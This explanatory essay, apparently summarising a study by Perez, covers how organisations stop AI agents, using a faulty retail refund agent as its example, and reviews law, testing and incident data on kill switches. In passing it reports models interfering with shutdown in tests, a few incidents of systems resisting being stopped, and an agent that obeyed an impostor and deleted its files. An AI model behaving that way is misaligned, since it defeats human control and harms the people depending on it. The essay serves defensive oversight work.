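Under this arrangement, far more people can stop the agent than can restart it, because wrongly stopping it and wrongly restarting it have very different costs. If a clerk notices a fault that makes every refund wrong but needs eight minutes to find a supervisor with the power to act, the delay costs $12,800. If the clerk can suspend payments alone and is mistaken, a ten-minute check delays 200 refunds. Even if only one such stop in 20 is justified, the arrangement pays for itself unless each needless stop costs more than about $670, or $3.40 for every customer who waits an extra ten minutes. A needless restart has no comparable benefit, and restarting too early brings the fault back.

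This reasoning fails where stopping is dangerous. An abrupt shutdown of a refinery can release heat and pressure that the running process controls. After a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond in 2012, California required refinery employers to authorize every employee to recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit to order one. A hospital could divide authority the same way for a robot that is holding a patient, so that anyone could raise the alarm and a trained person would choose how to stop the robot.

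When an alarm only recommends a stop, the person who raises it must be told that it was received. On modern British trains, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station on the London Underground. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw little or no response and could not open the doors. About 13 of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. Perez notes that the alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers that the driver had received it. A clerk who reports the refund agent and hears nothing may likewise conclude that reporting is pointless, or try something worse, such as unplugging a server.

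### The escalator at Davis station

Giving everyone the authority to stop a machine does not ensure that anyone will. Shortly before 5 a.m. on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in the Boston area. He was caught in the steps, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than 20 minutes. Two briefly pulled at him and moved on, but nobody pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

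The riders needed no permission, password or expertise to use the stop button. They may have missed it, thought it was for staff, or not realized how serious the emergency was, and each explanation calls for a different remedy. The transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody pressed the stop button within about two minutes. The campaign may have helped, but news of the first death could have had the same effect, and one rescue is weak evidence for either.

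Publicizing emergency stop controls can also invite misuse. Washington's transit authority once did not advertise its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. The British train operator Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious alarm activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each.

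Training and an explicit duty to act do not solve the problem either. Airline pilots must abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites. Most of the landings they continue presumably end well, which teaches them that continuing is safe. A supervisor who has seen 50 false alarms likewise learns that it is safe to let the refund agent continue. The retailer should therefore keep its automatic cap on suspect refunds, however many employees it authorises to stop the agent.

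### One person or two

Some organisations require two people to approve a dangerous action. The best-known case is nuclear weapons, where acting wrongly is far worse than acting late. Stopping the refund agent too late, however, is usually worse than stopping it wrongly. Suppose two employees are on duty and each has an independent 80% chance of acting in time. If either can stop the agent, the chance that it is stopped in time is 96%. If both must agree, the chance falls to 64%.

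By the same arithmetic, two reviewers who must both approve a restart will catch more inadequate repairs than one. If each independently spots 70% of them, together they catch 91%. In practice they will probably catch fewer, because the second reviewer tends to trust the first. The retailer can reduce this effect by having the manager examine the test results before seeing the engineer's recommendation.

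Two approvals also make sense for actions that look like part of stopping the agent but destroy something, such as deleting its memory or cancelling every pending refund. An employee acting alone should be able to freeze those refunds, since they can still be paid or cancelled later.

### Emergency access

In an emergency, the person on duty may need a power that would be unsafe to hold every day. Hospitals and IT departments handle this with "break-glass" access, named after the glass panel over a fire alarm. It lets someone bypass the usual approval, on the understanding that others will review what they did.

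Suppose the agent keeps paying after the supervisor suspends it, and only an administrator's account at the payment provider can freeze the money. If ordinary approval for that account takes 40 minutes, the retailer loses $64,000. If the engineer on call can open a sealed emergency account in two minutes, it loses $3,200.

The account has to work when other systems fail, so it should not depend on the company's normal sign-on system or on the agent. Opening it should alert several people at once, and the access should expire after an hour or so. The next day, someone other than the engineer who used it should review the log and change the password. If staff open the account every week, either their normal permissions are too narrow or they are avoiding the approval process.

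Ideally, the emergency account can freeze payments but not make or unfreeze them. A thief who stole the password could then disrupt the business but not take money, so the retailer could make the account easier to reach with less risk.

### Protecting good-faith stops

Staff will hesitate to stop a system if they expect punishment for being wrong, but they may also expect blame for failing to stop it. Perez uses "liability sponge", a term from research on automation, for a person who takes the blame for a machine without real control over it. The late-shift supervisor would be one if the retailer made them responsible for the agent's losses but gave them only a dashboard that lagged by ten minutes.

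The law protects some similar conduct. American workers may refuse work that they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury, a right the Supreme Court recognised in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). California and Connecticut forbid developers of the most advanced AI models from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Neither protection would help a clerk who suspends a refund agent, because the clerk faces no physical danger, the retailer does not develop such models, and the state laws cover reporting a danger rather than stopping a system.

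The retailer therefore needs its own rule. It could promise in writing not to discipline anyone for a stop made in the honest belief that something was wrong, even if the stop proves needless. But if a supervisor's bonus depends on the number of refunds processed each hour, every stop still costs them money, so time lost to a good-faith stop should not count against that target.

### Securing the stop against misuse

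An attacker may want to trigger a stop as well as prevent one. A competitor could shut down the retailer's refunds during the Christmas season, and an extortionist could threaten repeated shutdowns. Perez describes a documented case in which an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges to a stranger who had only changed a display name to match the owner's.

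A stop command therefore needs checks on who sent it and whether that person may order that particular intervention. Like the stop itself, both checks should happen outside the agent. They can be light for a limited stop. For example, an employee who is already logged in could suspend the agent's payments with one click, while a request to the payment provider to freeze the whole account might need a call back to a known number. Logging each stop under the employee's name also discourages pranks, whereas people can press an escalator's stop button anonymously.

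However, requiring credentials can exclude the person who most needs to act. In one of Perez's hypothetical cases, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account. Perez would require agent-controlled equipment to have a clearly marked manual control that anyone present could use without credentials or technical knowledge. This is sensible for ovens and robots, since the people within reach of the control are often the people in danger. It would add little to the refund agent because the people it harms are not nearby.

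Attackers can also target the mechanism that carries out the stop. In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was designed to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state, and they discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An attacker who reached the refund agent's monitor could raise its cap on suspect refunds to a million, and nothing would look wrong until a fault occurred. Changes to the stop's settings should therefore require the same two approvals as a restart.

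### How well people override AI

Automation bias leads people who supervise AI to accept its output when it is wrong, and algorithm aversion leads them to overrule it when it is right.

In a 2023 experiment published in *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms using suggestions supposedly from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 45%, so even they misgraded more than half of the mammograms where the suggestion needed correcting.

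Routine makes people even worse at intervening. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, described earlier, those who had already answered many harmless requests were less likely to reject the dangerous command. That test was closer to the job of a refund reviewer, who sees hundreds of ordinary claims for each bad one.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied the opposite mistake in experiments published in 2015. Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts and chose whether to rely on a statistical model or on human judgement. Those who had seen the model forecast and err were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform a person.

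The two mistakes can cancel out the benefit of having a person involved. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. This average covers so many different tasks that it is a poor guide to any particular one, but it undermines the assumption that adding a reviewer always makes a system safer.

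A simple condition shows when a reviewer helps. If the agent decides a share e of claims wrongly, and the reviewer corrects a share c of those errors but overturns a share f of the correct decisions, the reviewer reduces the total number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

Suppose the refund agent gets 2% of claims wrong and the reviewer catches half of these errors. The reviewer then does more harm than good if they overturn more than about 1% of the correct decisions. If a fault makes half of the agent's decisions wrong, the same reviewer can overturn almost half of the correct ones and still help. Human override is therefore most useful when the system is failing badly. A reviewer who sees ten improper refunds in a row, however, has more reason to stop the agent than to keep correcting it.

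People can also see an alarm and explain it away. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, the control room received several high-pressure alarms. Staff blamed a familiar problem with condensed water in the pipes, but the cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical whose release killed four workers. The refund agent's supervisor might similarly blame a surge of unmatched refunds on a slow warehouse scanner, because the scanner caused the last one.

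### Does human oversight legitimise flawed systems?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies and drew a harsher conclusion from this kind of evidence. Its author, Ben Green, argued that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems look legitimate by adding a check that does not work. An agency can defend a poor algorithm by pointing to the official who signs off each decision, and can blame that official when something goes wrong. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works, and submit that evidence to public review, before they adopt the algorithm.

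Crootof, Kaminski and Price agree that combining people and machines can bring out the worst of both, but they point out that a person may be involved for reasons other than correcting errors, such as justifying a decision, treating the people it affects with dignity, or being accountable for it. They want lawmakers to specify the person's role before requiring human involvement. A customer who has lost a claim may value a hearing from a member of staff even if staff rarely change the result. But that benefit does not justify a policy that relies on the reviewer for accuracy.

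According to Sterz and colleagues (2024), a human overseer needs four things to be effective: the power to change the outcome, adequate information about the system, enough self-control to stay attentive, and suitable intentions. A supervisor with no authority and a slow dashboard lacks the first two. These conditions show where a particular arrangement could be improved, although meeting all of them for a reviewer who handles hundreds of claims a day would be expensive.

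Perez instead separates stopping from oversight. A stop is a last resort that may not need a person, since a machine can stop itself and then call someone. Aircraft already have flight-control systems that can overrule the crew. This answers part of Green's objection, but people still have to set the limits, judge cases the limits don't cover, and decide when to restart.

Green's argument is strongest against policies that require a person to approve each decision and then treat the result as safe. It is weaker against a stop that backs up an automatic cap, because the company then does not depend on people watching constantly. The retailer could keep reviewers for customers' benefit, but it should not count them as a safeguard against wrong payments until it has measured how many they catch.

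### Legal duties in Europe, the United States and South Korea

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed duties, which apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. Point 4(d) of the European Commission's *Article 14* contains the override requirement described earlier and also lets overseers decide not to use the system in a particular situation. Point 4(e) contains the stop-button requirement and specifies that the system must halt in a safe state. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, has to build these capabilities in.

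If a provider has reason to consider that a system it has released does not comply with the Act, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and to inform its distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using it.

Article 26(5) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform first the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

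None of these three articles applies yet to high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated July 8, amended the Act and postponed them, partly because the European standards bodies missed their deadlines for the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. Under the amended *Article 113*, the three articles apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

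A shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk under the Act, so even after those dates the retailer may have no duty to give it a stop button. The US standards agency's AI Risk Management Framework is a better fit because it applies to AI of any kind, but it is voluntary. Its outcome MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use, such as a refund agent that refunds customers for goods they have kept. It also calls for assigning responsibility for these actions.

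In South Korea, Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency request an "emergency shutdown" if it is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Companies that develop, use or provide the technology must comply unless they have good cause not to. The article's weakness is that it does not oblige companies to build the capability before a request arrives. The science minister may publish minimum protection measures that include emergency shutdown and recommend that companies adopt them. A separate Korean law on AI, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation after an investigation, which is too slow for an emergency.

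### What the instruments leave open

Seven of the 40 instruments in Perez's survey have binding stopping requirements: the EU and Korean laws, Vietnam's AI law, a second Korean act, two sets of Chinese measures and California's AI Transparency Act. The 40 include 13 similar American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which has such a requirement. If those laws count as a single entry, the share with binding requirements rises from about 18% to 25%.

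Only three of the seven, those in the EU and Vietnamese laws and Korea's informatization act, provide for stopping a system in operation. The rest mostly concern a service or a particular use. California's law, for instance, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has removed the system's ability to label AI-generated content, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

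Perez identifies four gaps, which follow from the four questions. The instruments do not cover every place where a stop might be needed. None in force addresses an agent's servers, processors or power supply, and none provides for a halt at several places at once.

The organisation with the authority to stop an AI system often lacks the technical capacity to do it. Under the EU AI Act, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it can become its legal provider. That company then has the duty to withdraw or disable the system, but is less able to do so than the original developer, which may still run the underlying model. The Act also specifies who must notify whom, but does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

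The company that would lose money by stopping usually judges whether the evidence justifies a stop. A European deployer decides whether it has "reason to consider" that a risk exists, using instructions written by the provider. Korea's test of imminent harm to life or body does not depend on the company's judgement, but it is so narrow that a fault costing customers millions would not meet it.

Finally, the law gives little weight to what outsiders know. Suppose 50 retailers use the same supplier's agent and one discovers a fault. Under rules like Article 26(5), that retailer would have to suspend its own use and report the problem, but would have no say in whether the agent keeps running at the other 49. Perez proposes that when a deployer submits credible evidence, the authority should have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision within a fixed period. This would help most when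 a fault affects many users but each sees only a few cases. The authority would need enough technical staff to meet the deadline, and regulators are only beginning to build that capacity.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would go further than any American law in force. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced it on July 23, 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. According to *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026), this power would apply in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model carries out a risky action that its developer did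 not intend.

As of early October 2026, the bill was with a House subcommittee. As Perez describes it, the bill covers several points that existing instruments leave open. A developer that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the government would have to decide within five days, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. However, an order could come only after an incident, and it would go to the company that operates the AI, not to the cloud providers that host it. The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting the system.

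## Testing stop mechanisms, and what incident records show

A stop that nobody uses can break without anyone noticing. Customers complain within minutes if the refund agent can no longer pay, but a button that suspends payments can lose its connection to the payment provider and look normal until somebody presses it. The causes are usually mundane: the provider changes its interface, developers add a kind of sub-agent that the stop does not cover, or the engineer whose phone unlocks the emergency account leaves the company.

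### How often an untested stop fails

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment that has to act when something goes wrong. Its usual measure for rarely used equipment is the average probability of failure on demand. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, describe this as the average share of the time between tests during which the equipment could not respond. A fault that appears at a random moment stays hidden for half the test interval on average, so for a single component Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, gives

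probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × τ ÷ 2

where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that nobody detects and τ is the time between tests. Suppose the refund agent's stop breaks 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. With yearly tests, it will fail 1 time in 20 when somebody needs it. With monthly tests, it will fail about 1 time in 240. For comparison, Jahanian calculates a target of about 1 in 480 for a safety function in a road tunnel.

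The approximation works only when λ × τ is much smaller than 1. For a stop that breaks twice a year and is tested yearly, it gives a 100% chance of failure, but the exact figure is about 57%. IEC 61508, the main functional safety standard, also uses this measure only for functions needed no more than once a year. A stop that staff use every week is in effect tested every week, if somebody checks whether it worked.

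More frequent tests are worthwhile if they cost less than the losses they prevent. Suppose the agent develops one serious fault a year, and a failed stop lets it pay wrong refunds for another hour, which costs $96,000. Testing monthly instead of yearly reduces the expected loss by about $4,400 a year, so the 11 extra tests save money if each costs less than $400.

The retailer could also add a second way of stopping the agent, such as the expiring payment credentials described earlier. If either path is enough by itself and both break at the same rate, the formula in Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* becomes

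(1 − β)² × λ²τ² ÷ 3 + β × λτ ÷ 2

where β is the share of failures that disable both paths at once. With yearly tests and no shared failures, the result is about 0.003, or 1 in 300. Multiplying 1 in 20 by 1 in 20 would give 1 in 400, but that is too optimistic, because both paths are most likely to be broken at the same time of year, just before the test.

If a tenth of failures are shared, the result rises to about 0.008, or 1 in 130. For instance, the button and the expiring credentials might depend on the same identity service. By this arithmetic, testing one path monthly helps the retailer more than adding a second path that shares a tenth of its failures and testing both yearly.

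A test can also miss faults. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) calls a test partial if it detects some failures and leaves others hidden. For example, pressing the button in a copy of the system checks the button but not the live credentials. Suppose a monthly test can find only four-fifths of possible faults, and the rest stay hidden for the stop's five-year life. Yokogawa's formula for a single path then gives a probability of failure of about 1 in 19, slightly worse than with a complete test once a year. Adding a complete yearly test would reduce it to about 1 in 75.

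The retailer also has to decide what to do when a test fails. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) sets out the standard's fuller formulas, which include repair time. Lundteigen and Rausand count known downtime only if the protected equipment keeps running during the repair. The retailer can therefore avoid the risk from this downtime by suspending the agent, or handing its work to the fixed rule for small claims, until the stop works again.

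### Why failure rates for software are hard to know

The rate of 0.1 failures a year is an assumption, and the retailer would struggle to replace it with a real figure. According to *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015), engineers use the measure to estimate how well a system performs despite random hardware failures. They can tell how fast relays corrode from records of thousands of them, but software does not wear out. A software stop usually breaks because somebody has changed something, so its failure rate depends on how often the company and its suppliers make changes. The retailer should therefore test the stop every month and after every change to the agent, its permissions or the provider's interface.

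*Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* models software differently, with a fixed probability of failure each time it is used. Under this model, a test provides evidence of how reliable the stop is, but makes it more reliable only if the test leads to a repair. After 12 successful monthly drills, the retailer can be 95% confident only that the probability of failure is below about 22%. To be equally confident that it is below 1 in 240, the retailer would need about 720 successes in a row, or 60 years of monthly drills. Automated tests could supply that many in a week, but only for the situations they simulate, and every change to the software weakens the earlier evidence.

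The draft third edition of one part of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) adds definitions for AI as a class of software technology and for levels of independence. These may help engineers describe an AI system and its stop mechanism consistently, but engineers cannot derive a failure rate from them.

### A test programme

Before the first test, the retailer has to decide what counts as a failure. Jahanian points out that a function that limits the harm from an accident can partly succeed. For example, engineers might count a ventilation damper as working if at least 60% of its louvres open. Similarly, a stop could end only three of the refund agent's four sub-agents. The retailer might count a drill as successful only if all four sub-agents end and no payment starts more than 30 seconds after the stop order.

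In the first live drill, a supervisor can stop a single session of the agent at a quiet hour while an engineer stands by with another way to stop it. Later drills should cover the whole agent. Testing only a copy is not enough, because the copy usually has different credentials, queues and network rules. A five-minute drill on the full system delays about 100 customers, which is tolerable for refunds, but a hospital should use a dummy to test a robot that lifts patients. Some drills should also be unannounced, to find out whether the staff on duty recognise the problem and know that they may act.

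Fault injection means deliberately causing failures to see how the system responds. The retailer could create test customers whose bank accounts it owns, submit refund claims for goods that were never returned, and check whether the cap on suspect refunds triggers. It could then break parts of the stop mechanism one at a time, by crashing the monitor, slowing the identity service or rejecting the first attempt to revoke a credential. Because some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, the retailer should also run drills in which the agent's program ignores the order to stop. Testing the session, credential and network stops separately would show which of them work alone.

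Testers should time each stop from the order to the agent's last action, using the payment provider's records because the dashboard may lag. They should investigate the slowest result, since an average can obscure it. If nine drills take 25 seconds each and the tenth takes 12 minutes, the average is about 95 seconds, but an agent that ran for 12 minutes would pay out $19,200.

To check whether anything still works after a stop, testers can list every sub-agent, scheduled task and credential before the drill. They can also start one extra sub-agent by an unusual route without telling the person who will order the stop. After the stop, they try to make a small payment with each old credential, and every attempt should fail. They need to keep watching at least until the longest-lived token has expired and any overnight tasks would have run.

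A restoration exercise tests whether a company can reverse an agent's actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI argue that the ability to stop an agent is not enough without ways to reverse its impact. The retailer could let the agent start 50 refunds to test accounts, stop it partway, and ask staff to find and cancel or reclaim each refund, using only the records that would survive a real incident. Staff should also load a backup into a separate database and compare it with the provider's records. Google Cloud recommends "agent undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions so that a company can reverse them as a unit. A company that uses them should test stopping the agent partway through a bundle.

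The record of each drill should include the date, the software versions, who ordered the stop, every timing, anything that survived the stop, and the repair and retest after any failure. An auditor checking the verification required by clause 8.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 could then see how the retailer reached its conclusion. The auditor should also see the failed drills, because two years without a failure could mean either that the stop is excellent or that the drills are too easy.

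### What to measure

A stop can work and still come too late. Jahanian describes research on fuel tank fires that distinguishes between the availability of firefighting equipment and its effectiveness. The crew and equipment may be ready but arrive after the fire has spread to a second tank. The retailer likewise needs to measure separately whether its stop works and how much harm it prevents.

| Measure | How to obtain it | Possible target for the refund agent |
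|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first injected wrong refund to the alarm | Two minutes |
| Time to decide | From the alarm to the order, if the alarm needs a person | Three minutes, then payments stop automatically |
| Time to take effect | From the order to the last payment in the provider's records | 30 seconds |
| Survivors | Sub-agents, tasks and credentials that still work after the stop | None |
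| Recovery | Share of test refunds that staff cancel or reclaim, and how long they take | Every pending refund within an hour |
| Failed stops | Failures divided by attempts, with drills and real stops shown separately | An investigation of every failure |
| Age of the last complete test | Days since the test, and changes to the system since then | No more than 31 days, and no untested changes |
| Needless stops | Real stops after which a check found no fault | No fixed target |

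A target of zero needless stops would discourage staff from acting. If the retailer records none in a year, staff may be waiting too long to stop the process.

### What stopped AI systems in recorded incidents

Drills show how one company's stop mechanism performs. For a wider view, Perez examined some 1,400 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of alleged harms and near harms involving AI. The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the database, and the incidents in the May 2026 version date from 2003 onwards.

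Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded every incident. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez decided some of the disputed cases personally and settled the rest with rules from a preregistered protocol. Removing 187 incidents in which AI was incidental left 1,213.

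In 972 of these cases, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Institutions made most of the 241 stops. Companies and other private bodies stopped systems in 76 cases, government agencies in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or infrastructure providers in 34. Microsoft, for example, took its chatbot Tay offline within a day after it began producing racist and antisemitic messages. A technical cutoff inside the system accounted for only 32 stops, or 13%.

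Of the 972 unstopped incidents, Perez found 340 in which somebody had a stop available and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop could have been available but was not, and what was missing depended heavily on the type of harm.

| Type of harm | Incidents with an absent stop | Legal or institutional authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 139 | 128 (92%) | 11 |
| Societal | 143 | 129 (90%) | 14 |
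| Informational | 286 | 236 (83%) | 50 |
| Physical | 64 | 13 (20%) | 51 |
| All | 632 | 506 (80%) | 126 |

American courts used COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, for years after researchers had documented its inaccuracy and racial skew. The authority to stop it was missing, because no institution had a structure for suspending it. A security robot that ran into a small child in a shopping mall lacked the technology to detect the hazard in time.

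Agentic systems more often lacked the technology, which was missing in 30 of the 35 agentic incidents with an absent stop. But 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, too few to say much about systems like the refund agent. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped, but this is weak evidence that such resistance will remain rare, because most of the records predate the widespread use of capable agents.

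### How far to trust the incident study

The 80% figure covers only reported incidents, so it is not the chance that a stop fails. A stop that prevents harm is unlikely to make the news. Suppose companies stop 900 of 1,000 faults before anyone outside notices. The other 100 cause reported harm, and nothing stops 80 of them. The database would show that 80% of incidents went unstopped, although only 8% of all faults did. Perez acknowledges this bias and notes that the database includes some near harms but does not label them consistently, which makes the bias hard to correct.

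In many incidents, it is also unclear what a stop would mean. If somebody makes a fake video with an AI tool and posts it online, a stop might mean blocking the tool, removing the video or suspending the account. A car crash may be over before anyone can react. Under Perez's rules, a withdrawal after the harm is complete is not a stop, so the mall incident counts as unstopped even though the mall withdrew its robots within days. The 80% therefore combines systems that continued to do harm for years with single events that could only have been prevented.

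The final coding classed none of the 1,213 incidents as impossible to stop. This result is less striking than it sounds because the coders knew how each incident had ended, and Perez's rules favoured feasibility in unresolved disputes. A stop that seems possible in hindsight may have required knowledge that nobody had at the time.

In 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Agreement also did not guarantee accuracy. Perez re-examined 24 cases on which the models agreed, chosen mainly because they were difficult or high-stakes, and changed the coding of five.

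The finding that authority was usually what was missing is the most fragile, because the coding rules classed harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms as legal gaps. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases of missing authority. If they were counted as technical gaps instead, the share of cases that lacked authority would fall from 80% to 41%. Reclassifying all 249 may be too harsh, since a legal duty to remove fake videos could do some good even without better technology, but much of the result still depends on how these harms are classified.

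The finding that most reported harms were not stopped is more reliable. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, nothing stopped the system in 83%. The difference between physical and other harms is also large, although Perez did not plan that comparison in advance.

### How many agents have a working stop

AgentStripes, the October 2026 scheme for grading released agents, treats an emergency stop as separate from the ability to pause or stop a single run from outside. Naik and colleagues assessed 30 public agents and rated emergency stops as adequate or better in 13 and as basic or absent in ten. The language models used as judges could not assess the other seven. Of the 30 agents, 24 had adequate ways to interrupt a run, but only nine had adequate ways to recover from actions with real-world effects.

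Like the scheme's other ratings, these are not based on actual runs. The scheme also classes emergency stops as an emerging practice, which counts towards an agent's score only if it raises the score. So a buyer who sees only the number of stripes cannot tell whether an agent has an emergency stop.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agent products as of the end of 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four acted autonomously but had no documented way to do this: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Some business platforms only let users stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. A retailer using one of these platforms would have to shut down its customer-service agent to stop a faulty refund agent.

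The index relies on public information and correspondence with developers, only four of whom provided substantive comments. A product may have a stop control that its documentation omits, or a documented one that fails. The products may also have changed in the past year. Together, the two studies suggest that stop controls are common but far from universal, and neither measures how often those controls work.

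Surveys of organisations could measure whether companies can stop the AI agents they already use, but many do not. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, in which 62% said they were at least experimenting with AI agents. This is evidence of interest in agents, but it does not show whether companies can control them. Staufer and colleagues also warn that such reports are prone to conflicts of interest and hype.

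Surveys by companies that sell monitoring or shutdown tools are weak evidence, because alarming results help sales and the respondents may not be typical. An independent survey would avoid the conflict of interest, but it would still reveal little if the only question were whether a company had a kill switch, because a manager could truthfully answer yes even if nobody had ever used it. It would be more useful to ask when the company last stopped the agent, how long that took, and what was still running afterwards.
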